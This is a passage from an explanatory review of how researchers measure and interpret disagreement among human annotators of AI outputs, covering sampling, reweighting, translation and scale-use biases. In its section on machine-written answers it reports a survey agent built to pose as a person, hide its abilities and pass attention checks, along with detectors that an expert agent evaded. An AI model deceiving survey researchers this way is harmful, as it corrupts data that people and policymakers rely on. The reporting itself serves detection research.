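For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write several answers at once that represent diverse values. Sets of four answers written this way included a traditional one 60% of the time. But the method makes values the most visible difference between the answers, so someone who would normally choose the clearest answer might choose the religious one when faith is what sets them apart. Disagreement in such a dataset shows how people would divide if chatbots offered these alternatives, which they now seldom do.

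### Different readings of the same word

Ghafouri and colleagues warned that annotators read "helpful" in different ways, but did not measure how often this happens. In PRISM's opening survey, nearly all participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They agreed much less about whether an AI should reflect their values, and scores on that question averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. The agreement on helpfulness may partly be agreement on the word rather than on what it means. Participants' importance ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer, although Kirk and colleagues note that the task's design could have weakened the link.

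Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted people to apply their own standards. This is a sensible way to find out what people like, but it doesn't show why they disagree. Annotators for Community Alignment explained 44% of their choices in writing, so researchers can at least check what they were judging in those cases.

PluriHarms gave participants a question about today's weather in Seattle as an example of 0 on its harm slider, and one about trafficking children across borders as an example of 100. Participants had to judge for themselves how much harm the points in between represented, so two people could hold the same view of a question about opening a lock without a key and still rate it 40 and 70.

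Another approach is to define the term, as D3CODE did for half of its participants. They received a note describing extremely offensive language as profanity or rude, hurtful language meant to insult a person or group. The other half used their own definitions. A calmly worded claim that one religion's followers are inferior could be extremely offensive by someone's own standard but not by that definition. Comparing the two halves could show how much disagreement a definition removes, though Davani and colleagues mainly analyze regions and moral values.

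In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined how 262 people rated Reddit comments for offensiveness and found that hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. The two groups may have understood the task differently, with older raters looking for offensive words and younger ones for offensive meanings. Or they may all have understood the task in the same way, and older people minded the words more.

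### Scales, pairs and ties

The answer format affects how much people seem to disagree. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same judges assess the same items in two formats, although the items were Chinese paintings rather than AI outputs. Fifteen experts, five for each type of painting, rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. On an index where 1 means everyone ranks the paintings identically, agreement was 0.70 for the ratings and 0.80 for the comparisons. Each expert made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but agreement was still higher for the comparisons when the team used equal numbers of each.

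Differences in how strictly people grade can't explain the gap, because the index uses only the order of the paintings, and taking a point off every painting doesn't change that order. More likely, a five-point scale is too coarse to separate similar paintings, or the experts' standards drifted as they worked. A slider like PRISM's is finer, but the standards of the people using it can still drift.

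Comparisons can also hide disagreement. Two annotators may rank three chatbot answers in the same order even though one considers all of them acceptable and the other considers all of them dangerous. Their comparisons would agree completely and leave out the disagreement that matters most for safety. Ratings and rankings from the same annotators can also conflict, as Bansal and colleagues found for a substantial fraction of items in earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite.

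If a comparison task has no tie option, an even split could mean that annotators can't tell two answers apart or that they are firmly divided. Bradley–Terry gives the two answers equal scores in both cases. Zhao and colleagues used an extended version of Bradley–Terry that also predicts how often people declare a tie. With slider data, the analyst decides what counts as a tie. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the models in PRISM, they set a tie threshold of five points, which determined whether a participant's small preferences counted.

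Groups can differ in how often they decline to answer. D3CODE participants could say that they didn't understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the East Asian group. Since all the comments were in English, these rates probably reflect willingness to admit confusion as well as comprehension. Davani and colleagues removed these answers before comparing regions. In regions where people rarely used the option, more of the remaining ratings may be guesses.

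### How much of the variation goes with groups

A rating can differ from the average because the item is worse than most, because the rater belongs to a stricter group or is strict for a member of that group, because the item bothers that rater in particular, or by chance. Researchers try to estimate how much of the total variation comes from each source, and demographic groups usually account for a small share.

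A small share can hide a large gap. In one DICES conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responded cheerfully. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. For two groups of equal size, the share of variation that goes with the group is:

share = (gap / 2)² / (p × (1 − p))

Here p is the average of the two groups' percentages. The share for this conversation is 12%. The second row below is the DICES example, and the others are invented.

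| Group 1 says unsafe | Group 2 says unsafe | Share of variation between groups | Two people in the same group disagree | Two people in different groups disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 68% |
| 70% | 36% | 12% | 44% | 56% |
| 60% | 40% | 4% | 48% | 52% |
| 55% | 45% | 1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

In all four rows, the groups' majorities are on opposite sides, even where group membership accounts for only 1% of the variation. In that case, knowing a person's group barely helps predict their answer, but a developer who sets each group's policy by majority would still give the groups opposite policies. The DICES example is uncertain because Homan and colleagues picked it as an illustration from 1,340 conversations, and with so few raters the margin of error on the gap is about 27 points.

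PluriHarms found that, averaged over many items, features of the prompts, such as a connection to child harm or crime, accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3%, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. A model based on a language model's internal representation of each prompt accounted for 39%, so differences between prompts probably explain at least that much of the variation. Most of the rest must come from chance and from individual differences that the traits don't capture, but the analysis doesn't separate the two. All the raters lived in the United States, so these figures don't cover differences between countries.

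The 2.3% may be mostly chance. Li and colleagues tested 13 traits on 100 people, and 13 irrelevant traits would be expected to account for about 13% of the differences in those people's average ratings by chance. If such differences make up a fifth of all the variation in PluriHarms, chance alone would produce a share of about 2.6%.

D3CODE is more informative about national groups. Davani and colleagues measured agreement on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within each of eight world regions, and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people in different regions. Sharing a region therefore made people only slightly more likely to agree. Agreement was low everywhere partly because the team had chosen half of the comments because they were likely to divide people.

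Davani and colleagues also list comments that the majority considered offensive in four regions but not in the other four. Such a split can occur by chance even when the regions don't differ. If half the people everywhere find a comment offensive, each region's majority is equally likely to go either way, and the eight regions will split evenly 27% of the time. With more than 4,500 comments, some of which needed only three raters per region, examples are easy to find.

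The shares also depend on which items are included. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of tweets that people labeled as sexist or not, attributes 92% of the variation to the tweets and the remaining 8% to demographics and unexplained error. Most of the variation lies between items when a dataset contains many obvious cases, and people disagree more when the cases are borderline. The same study found that annotators from Africa had only 0.06 times other annotators' odds of calling a tweet sexist, so they would label a tweet sexist about 6% of the time if others did so half the time. A group that differs this much can still account for little of the total variation if it is a small part of the sample.

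### Groups or the individuals in them

Some published group differences may come from a few unusual individuals. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, first analyzed the Reddit ratings mentioned above and found that Black annotators rated comments 0.18 points higher than the reference group did on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.09. Their model allowed for differences between comments but not between individual annotators. Each person rated about 50 comments, so the model counted one very strict person as about 50 separate pieces of evidence.

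The size of this problem depends on how much people differ in overall strictness. If n is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of variation that comes from such differences, the margin of error should be larger by a factor of:

√(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 50 ratings each and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 3.3, so the margin would grow from 0.09 to about 0.29, larger than the difference Pei and Jurgens found. When Maurer and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a term for each annotator, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself. The same was true of a second dataset, on hate speech. Their method is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero, so these results don't rule out modest group differences.

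Average effects can also hide disagreement when groups differ in opposite directions on different items. If religious annotators rate spiritual replies 20 points higher than others do and secular replies 20 points lower, the two groups' averages are the same, and religion appears to have no effect. To detect such differences, researchers have to test whether a trait's effect depends on the item. Li and colleagues did this and found many such effects, but the largest was only 0.036 standard deviations.

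Even when groups account for only a small share of the disagreement, the rest can reflect lasting individual patterns, rather than noise, that the group average doesn't show. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a participant's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the average ratings of all participants instead.

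Some of those patterns may reflect how people use the slider rather than their views about harm. Someone who rates everything between 60 and 90 is easier to predict from past ratings, whatever they believe. One way to separate the two would be to test whether the model can predict the order in which a person ranks the prompts, because using only part of the scale doesn't change that order.

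## Who answers, and who is missing

A dataset describes only the people who answered. If people with certain views are more likely to answer, the average will be wrong, but how this changes the gap between two countries depends on who is missing from each. For example, if a website attracts only young adults, and young adults in two countries agree with each other but older adults don't, the site's data will show agreement between countries that differ.

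The opposite happens when a site reaches different groups in each country. In this invented case, the site asks people in two countries whether a car should always save the larger group. Both countries have as many younger adults as older ones, but the site spread through student forums in country A and through a television report in country B.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Support among younger adults | 80% | 80% |
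| Support among older adults | 50% | 50% |
| Support in the whole population | 65% | 65% |
| Younger adults' share of the sample | 90% | 50% |
| Support in the sample | 77% | 65% |

The 12-point gap comes entirely from recruitment, and more visitors from the same sources would not shrink it.

### The Moral Machine's visitors

The Moral Machine spread through its visitors, who saw after each session how their choices compared with other people's and could share the result on social networks. Awad and colleagues chose this viral approach because recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been extremely difficult. Country samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people, but even a very large sample may not represent the country's population.

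The team's information about the visitors comes from an optional demographic survey, which about a fifth of them filled in. About 70% of those respondents were men, and most had gone to college and were in their 20s or 30s. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, reused the survey's age groups, in which "younger" meant 18 to 21 and "older" meant 32 and over. So the finding that older and younger visitors lean the same way is only weak evidence about the elderly, who have the most to lose from a rule that spares the young. Kim and colleagues also found that visitors' choices differed more by age and gender than by the other characteristics they compared, and the sample was badly skewed on both.

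Still, the gender skew could explain only a small part of the differences between countries. Men and women differ by 6 points in how often they spare female characters, so a sample that was 70% male would differ by only 1.2 points from one that was 50% male. In the published plots, the share of choices favoring female characters ranges from about 50% to 65% across countries.

Visitors from countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing people of higher status. Awad and colleagues suggest in their supplement that the site may have attracted too many high-status people, especially in unequal countries. If so, part of the pattern would reflect who visited the site rather than views in the country as a whole. But income, like the other characteristics in the survey, had little effect on choices, so differences in visitors' incomes between countries probably explain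 only a little of the pattern.

### Reweighting the sample

Post-stratification corrects a sample's composition by counting some respondents more than others. The analyst divides people into groups, such as age bands, and gives everyone in a group the weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

For country A in the invented case, the calculation is:

| | Share of population | Share of sample | Weight | Support |
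|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 80% |
| Older adults | 50% | 10% | 5.00 | 50% |
| Reweighted total | | | | 65% |

This recovers the true figure and removes the false gap with country B, but it makes the estimate less precise. Because each older respondent now counts five times, a sample of 1,000 is about as precise as an evenly weighted sample of 360.

Awad and colleagues tried this for the United States, using census data with 15 million records. They divided people into 300 groups by age, gender, income and education. 280 of the groups included survey takers, and the researchers dropped the other 20, which held less than 4% of the census records. Only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed noticeably. The five strongest preferences barely changed and kept their order. This is good evidence that the surplus of young men did not produce the main American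 results.

It is weaker evidence about differences between countries, because testing those would require repeating the weighting in the other 129. In a country with 101 visitors, most of the 300 groups would be empty. The weights also did not account for politics, religion or interest in technology.

Reweighting assumes that people who took part resemble people in the same group who didn't, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. It fails when participation depends on the attitude that the survey measures. Suppose that in country A, people who want cars to save the larger group are twice as likely to visit the site as other people of the same age. Recorded support then rises to 89% among younger adults and 67% among older ones. Weighting each age group correctly gives 78%, but the true figure is 65%. If true support is also 65% in country B and views don't affect participation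 there, the countries will appear 13 points apart, even though both samples match their populations by age.

Something similar may have happened on the Moral Machine. People who found it offensive to choose between a doctor and a homeless person could close the page, so many who wanted personal features ignored may be missing from the data. Weighting the responses by age or income would not correct for their absence.

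The team's main defense was that its results fit known differences between countries. The more a country differed from the United States in the World Values Survey, the more its participants' choices differed from Americans' choices, with a correlation of 0.49. Pure noise would not produce that correlation, but selective recruitment could contribute to it, because internet access and interest in self-driving cars also vary with wealth and culture.

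Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors to their website resemble the people most likely to adopt self-driving cars early. That makes the data more useful to a company predicting sales than to a government, which also has to consider pedestrians who will never buy such a car.

Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) rejected that use of the results in a letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. The Moral Machine team had already conceded that its sample was self-selected and might not match any country's population, and that policymakers should not treat the data as definitive. It hoped governments would hold inclusive public consultations instead.

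### Recruiting annotators

Companies and researchers often find annotators on the same online platforms that supply survey respondents, and pay them by the task or by the hour. Each platform's rules affect who takes part. For a survey about drones in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) accepted only Americans whose earlier clients had approved more than 98% of their work, and paid them $1.25 for five minutes. Approval requirements like this favor experienced workers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 people on Prolific, 40% of whom had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. People who take surveys for much of the day may answer differently from people who seldom take them, even if the two groups match on age and gender.

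A platform's location records can also be wrong. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with a history of providing poor data. When researchers showed them pictures of objects such as an eggplant, which Indians call brinjal, 96% used the Indian-English names. If a study counts such workers as Americans, its American results will move towards Indian ones, and the study will understate any real difference between the countries.

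The number of annotators is often small compared with the number of labels. The 115 people who labeled Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset averaged about 1,470 comparisons each. Suppose some annotators consistently prefer cautious answers and the rest don't. Even if the 115 were a random sample of the public and had equal workloads, the estimated share of people who prefer cautious answers would have a margin of error of about 9 points, however many comparisons they made. If 20 of them did 80% of the work, the margin would be about 18 points, roughly the same as for 31 people with equal workloads.

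Later projects, such as PRISM, Community Alignment and D3CODE, recruited more widely. PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, with samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States.

A broader pool of raters can reverse the majority label on a single item. In DICES, 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters judged a conversation about a lynching tree "unsafe". At those rates, 39% of a panel with one Black rater for every nine white raters would be expected to call it unsafe, compared with 53% of an evenly split panel. This example is extreme, though, and the majority changes only when Black raters make up more than about 41% of the panel. In D3CODE, people from the same region agreed only slightly more than people from different regions, so adding regions would usually change the average rating much less.

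Recruiting a more varied pool may also have little effect on the trained model if the candidate answers are too alike. The Community Alignment team's training experiment showed that a model learns little about values from such answers, and this would still be true if a more varied group chose among them. To isolate the effect of recruitment, developers could train the same model twice on the same candidate answers, once with ratings from a narrow pool and once with ratings from a broader pool of the same size.

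### Machine-written answers

Some respondents may be AI agents. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that completes surveys as an invented person. It remembers its earlier answers, moves the mouse and makes typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. To hide its abilities, it nearly always declined when a survey asked for something most people can't do, such as writing FORTRAN code.

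Westwood showed what such an agent can do, but not how many are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that the debate mixes up three things: people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain accounts on a platform without human involvement. Maintaining an account is much harder, because platforms track accounts over time. One co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction helps explain why recent estimates differ so much.

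| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People who seemed to use AI for at least one written answer | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific) |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Suspected AI agents | 11–16% | 1% or less |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed any of five AI tests | 41% | 6–20% |

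Xu and Malkin collected their data from 250 people in mid-2025 and could not confirm which answers came from an AI. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. The suspected AI agents in that study behaved more like scripted bots than chatbots. Prolific funded the study and built its detector. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't released the detector (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026).

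The third estimate has the clearest benchmark because Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. The 6% failure rate on Prolific was not significantly higher. The tests can also flag people who paste text or look up answers, so the 41% failure rate on Mechanical Turk may overstate the share of agents there. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but many published studies used it.

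Detection works better on behavior than on text. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that programs for spotting AI-written text did little better than chance against agents imitating whole respondents, although the agents' behavior across a survey still left traces. The most effective test in Zhang and colleagues' study checked typing behavior for signs such as an unusually even rhythm. But an expert who knew all their tests built an agent that the tests never caught, though it took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to earn $1.

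That would deter someone who wants the payment, but not someone who wants to change the result. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election. At $6.23 each, 52 answers would cost about $324, though the person would also have to get the accounts into the sample.

AI-written responses are easier to submit to surveys with a public link. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a 2025 survey, promoted partly on social media, that received 32 responses in three weeks. By the following week the total had risen to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them. The Moral Machine's published answers predate AI tools that can do this, but a new version of the site would be exposed to the same problem.

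### How machine answers change a gap

Answers from AI agents can create an apparent difference between countries if one country's sample contains more of them. Suppose 60% of people in both countries support a rule, and 95% of the agents' answers support it. If agents make up 5% of one sample and 40% of the other, measured support is 62% in the first and 74% in the second. A researcher could get such a gap by using a well-screened platform in one country and a poorly screened one in the other.

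Zhang and colleagues found such a gap when they asked two samples how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After they removed flagged responses from both samples, the averages were 1.22 and 0.85. The gap had shrunk by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the flagged responses may have come from people who use AI on surveys and sincerely consider it acceptable, so removing them may also have removed real opinions.

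If both samples contain the same share of AI agents and the agents answer the same way in both, a real gap shrinks, just as it does with random answers. With 20% agents in each sample, a 10-point gap becomes 8 points. AI answers can also hide a disagreement between people with strong views. *Plausible but Not Valid (2026)* found that AI respondents favored the middle of a scale where people would strongly agree or disagree.

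Agents that imitate particular groups could instead exaggerate the differences between them. Kim and colleagues gave Moral Machine dilemmas to language models and told them to answer as, for example, a conservative or a progressive. Human choices varied little with politics, but the choices of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, varied widely. When answering as a progressive, it even reversed its usual preference for sparing people of higher status. Agents with invented national identities might likewise answer according to stereotypes. Westwood's agent could often guess a study's hypothesis, so in a survey comparing cultures, such agents might produce the difference the researchers expected.

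Chatbot use is harder to detect in preference datasets, because many annotation tasks require only a click or a slider setting. An annotator who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better leaves no text for a detector to examine and no typing rhythm to measure. If many annotators consult the same chatbot, their ratings will agree more than their own views do, and a model trained on those ratings will learn the chatbot's preferences as if they were human ones.

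## Translation and whether groups answer the same question

Even with representative samples of real people, a gap between two countries can be misleading if their respondents were in effect answering different questions. A translated word may not mean the same thing as the original, people in one country may be answering in a second language, or people in both countries may hold the same view but mark it at different points on the scale.

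### Translating the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine opened in English only. Between November 2016 and March 2017, Awad and colleagues added Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. For each language, two bilingual native speakers translated the text from English and then back into English. Comparing the back-translation with the original exposes mistakes such as a missing "not".

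The site also relied little on words, because the dilemmas were drawings with optional descriptions. To check whether language had produced the three clusters of countries, the team reran the analysis without the answers for which visitors had opened the description. The resulting tree of countries was essentially the same.

This check rules out the translated descriptions as the main cause of the clusters. If the Japanese term for "homeless person" sounded more sympathetic than the English one, it could have swayed only visitors who read it. But everyone had to read the question and the site's instructions in some language. They also had to interpret the pictures, and the team acknowledged that it may not be obvious who a character is, such as a female doctor. Relying on pictures makes this problem worse if people in one country take a figure in a suit for an executive and people in another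 take him for an ordinary office worker.

The check also looked at the overall grouping of countries, which can stay the same while the gap on one attribute changes. A stronger test would compare the language versions within one country, such as Switzerland, or randomly assign bilingual visitors to a language.

### Moral words without exact equivalents

Back-translation is less useful when two words are each other's standard translation but people use them differently. The usual Chinese word for "immoral" is *bu daode*, and a translator will normally turn it back into "immoral", so the pair passes the check.

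Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Immorality East and West*, asked Chinese and Western participants for examples of immoral behavior and studied which acts people called immoral. Westerners tied the word closely to harm, while Chinese participants were more likely to use it for uncivilized behavior than for exceptionally harmful behavior. Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, found that Americans distinguished typically immoral acts from typically uncultured ones much more sharply than people in mainland China distinguished the corresponding Chinese categories.

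The Moral Machine mostly avoided this problem by asking what the car should do, but a study of chatbots could easily have it. Suppose an American and a Chinese annotator agree that a reply is crude and will hurt nobody. If asked whether the reply is immoral, the American might say no and the Chinese annotator might say yes. Asking them separately about rudeness and likely harm would reveal that they agree on both.

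Repeating the question would not reveal the mismatch, just as it would not for annotators who read "helpful" differently.

### Moral judgments in a second language

Even a perfect translation doesn't help people who have to answer in a foreign language. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) tested whether this changes moral judgments, using the version of the trolley problem that involves pushing a man off a footbridge to his death. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 317 people in the United States, South Korea, France and Israel to answer in their native language or a foreign one. Of those answering in their native language, 20% said they would push the man, compared with 33% of those answering in a foreign language.

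The second experiment had 725 participants, who were native speakers of either English or Spanish and had learned the other language later. Overall, 18% would push the man when they answered in their native language and 44% when they answered in the foreign one. Because the experiment used both languages with both groups, it also shows what happens to a comparison between groups:

| Would push the man | Asked in English | Asked in Spanish |
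|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 18% | 40% |
| Native Spanish speakers | 47% | 19% |
| Gap | 29 points | 21 points, reversed |

When each group used its own language, the gap was one point. A researcher who tested everyone in English would have concluded that Spanish speakers were far more willing to sacrifice one person for five, while testing everyone in Spanish would have led to the opposite conclusion.

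Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the rise from 18% to 44%. Random answers would push a low percentage towards 50%, but a rise this large would require about four in five of the people using a foreign language to answer at random. The same participants also judged the switch version of the problem. That much random answering would have cut support for diverting the train from 81% to about 56%, but support in the foreign language was 80%.

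The second experiment had a weakness, though. Everyone in a classroom used the same language, so differences between classes could have affected the results.

### How large the foreign-language effect is

Later research found a smaller effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 97 results from 46 samples with 9,672 participants. They measured the effect in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

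| Type of judgment | Effect of a foreign language |
|---|---|
| All types | 0.23 |
| Personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge | 0.32 |
| Impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch | 0.11 (no reliable effect) |
| Everyday moral evaluations | 0.12 (no reliable effect) |

If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.32 raises the share who would push the man from 20% to about 30%. The shift from 18% to 44% in Costa and colleagues' second experiment corresponds to an effect of about 0.76.

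The answer format also mattered. For impersonal dilemmas, Zhu and colleagues found an effect of 0.27 in studies that used rating scales, but only 0.05 in studies with two possible answers. A rating scale can record a change of opinion too small to turn a no into a yes.

Other reviews disagree about the size of the effect and who shows it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis in which even the effect for personal dilemmas fell below the usual threshold for a small effect. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) confirmed the effect for footbridge dilemmas and found that more proficient speakers were less likely to sacrifice the one person. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) found that proficiency made no difference but that the similarity of the two languages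 did.

Some studies have found no effect of language on moral decisions. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, gave 16 dilemmas to 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish well from an early age, and language made no difference. This is weak evidence against an effect in people who learned their second language later. Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026), in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, also found no effect on decisions in two preregistered studies. But in the first study, people using a foreign language took longer, felt less sure of their answers and changed them more often when allowed to reconsider.

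Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) measured emotions in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* and found that a foreign language weakened them in both the footbridge and the switch dilemma, but changed judgments only in the footbridge dilemma. They propose that a foreign language makes social and moral norms come to mind less easily. In other scenarios, they found an effect when the proposed action broke such a norm.

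### English-only datasets with international annotators

These findings are a concern for datasets such as D3CODE and PRISM, in which annotators around the world judge text that is entirely or almost entirely in English.

In such a dataset, nearly everyone in some countries answers in their first language, while nearly everyone in others answers in a second language. If the regional averages differ, researchers can't tell how much of the gap comes from culture and how much from language. Adjusting for age or education doesn't help, because culture and language still vary together.

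Most annotation tasks are closer to everyday moral evaluations than to pushing a man off a bridge, so working in a foreign language may have only a small effect on the judgments. Offensive language could be an exception. Costa and colleagues cite evidence that emotional phrases feel less forceful and cause weaker skin responses in a foreign language. An American might rate an English insult 4 out of 5, while a Brazilian who understands it but feels its force less might rate it 3. Their reactions to the English comment would really differ, but that would not show that Brazilians are more tolerant of insults.

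Hu and colleagues' findings suggest another possible distortion. If second-language annotators change their minds more often, their ratings are noisier, which would make any preference they share look weaker than it is.

Researchers could randomly give half the annotators in each country a translation and compare the two halves. This would show how much the language of the task matters, but it would bring back the problem of translated words. Insults are particularly hard to translate because a literal version may not be insulting.

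### Using the scale differently

Two people can read a question in the same way and hold the same view, yet choose different numbers. Psychologists describe this with a simple model:

x = τ + λξ + error

Here x is the answer a person gives and ξ is the attitude behind it. The loading λ is how much the expected answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer when the attitude is zero, and the error is chance variation.

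Suppose people in countries A and B have the same average attitude of 3 towards strict chatbot rules, and λ is 1 in both. The intercept is 0 in A and 0.5 in B, perhaps because people in B are readier to agree with any statement. The average answers are then:

Country A: 0 + 1 × 3 = 3.0

Country B: 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 3.5

Country B appears to want stricter rules even though the attitudes are equal.

Measurement invariance means that the model's numbers are the same in every group. Researchers usually test it in steps, each of which permits more comparisons:

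| Level | What has to match across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which attitude | Whether the attitude has the same structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings (λ) | How the attitude relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts (τ) | Average attitudes |

Countries A and B have the same loading but different intercepts, so the question passes the metric test and fails the scalar one. Researchers could still study whether older people in each country want stricter rules, but they could not compare the national averages.

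These tests require several questions about the same attitude. With only one question, averages of 3.0 and 3.5 fit two explanations equally well: different attitudes with equal intercepts, or equal attitudes with different intercepts. If B scores 0.5 higher than A on one question but the same on four others, that question is probably faulty. But if B scores 0.5 higher on all five and the loadings are equal, researchers using the test will attribute the whole gap to attitudes, even if people in B simply agree with everything. Passing the scalar test is therefore good evidence that no single question is faulty, but weak evidence against a bias that affects every question alike.

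### Response styles

This kind of bias is called a response style, a habit of using a scale in a certain way regardless of the question, such as agreeing with most statements, choosing the ends of the scale or staying near the middle. In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales among East Asian and North American Students*, Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) found that Japanese and Chinese students used the midpoint more than American and Canadian students did, and that American students used the extremes most.

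The language of a questionnaire can also change a person's response style. *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research* (Harzing, 2006) compared students in 26 countries who answered questionnaires in English or in their native language. Those who answered in English chose the middle of the scale more often and the extremes less often. In an English-only dataset, this could make annotators in non-English-speaking countries look more moderate than they are.

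Some respondents tend to agree with every statement, and researchers can reduce the effect of this by wording half of the statements in the opposite direction. Asking respondents to choose between two options, as in the Moral Machine or a comparison of chatbot answers, avoids the problem because there is no agreement scale.

### Finding the questions that behave differently

Differential item functioning occurs when people from two groups who have the same underlying attitude tend to answer a particular question differently. To detect it, researchers first match people on their answers to other questions. For example, they might take American and Indian annotators who each called half of a set of chatbot replies unsafe, then compare their answers about one more reply. If 60% of these Americans and 40% of these Indians call it unsafe, general strictness can't easily explain the gap, so something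 about that reply is affecting the groups differently.

The method assumes that the questions used for matching measure the same attitude and work equally well in both groups. If Indian annotators answer all the questions more leniently, matching treats that leniency as part of their attitude and won't detect it.

A positive result can also reflect a real moral disagreement. In the DICES dataset, Black raters were much more likely than white raters to call the chatbot's reply about a lynching tree unsafe. If a gap remained after researchers matched the raters on general strictness, the test would flag the conversation as working differently in the two groups. That might be a reason to drop a question from a mathematics exam, but here the Black raters may be reacting to a history that the white raters know less about or feel less strongly about. Dropping the conversation as faulty would then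 remove that disagreement from the data.

### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can also correct for differences in how people use a scale by having everyone rate the same short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked people in China and Mexico to rate their own say in government, and that of invented people with varying amounts of political influence. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents did, although China had no competitive national elections. When the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's own ratings of the vignettes, Mexican respondents had more say than the Chinese respondents by this measure.

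The same approach could work for harm ratings. In this invented case, two annotators rate a chatbot's reply after rating two sample replies:

| | Mild sample | Serious sample | Reply of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Annotator 2 | 50 | 80 | 65 |

They rate the reply 30 points apart, but both place it between the mild and the serious sample, so they count as agreeing after the correction.

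The anchoring vignette method relies on two assumptions. Response consistency means each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the thing being studied. Vignette equivalence means everyone sees a vignette as describing the same level of what is being measured, apart from random variation. The second assumption is fairly plausible when a vignette describes how much influence someone has, because that is largely a matter of fact.

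Vignette equivalence is much less plausible for moral judgments. Annotator 2 may sincerely believe that all three replies are more harmful than annotator 1 does. The correction would then treat a disagreement about values as a difference in scale use and remove it. Researchers could reduce this risk by writing vignettes about consequences, such as how many people a reply would injure, but annotators may still disagree about how bad those consequences are. If annotators rank the sample replies in different orders, vignette equivalence has very likely failed.

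### Whether failed tests invalidate country comparisons

Survey researchers have argued for years over what to do when a question fails these tests. Indexes from the World Values Survey often fail scalar tests across dozens of countries, and some methodologists conclude that such failures make comparing national averages unjustified.

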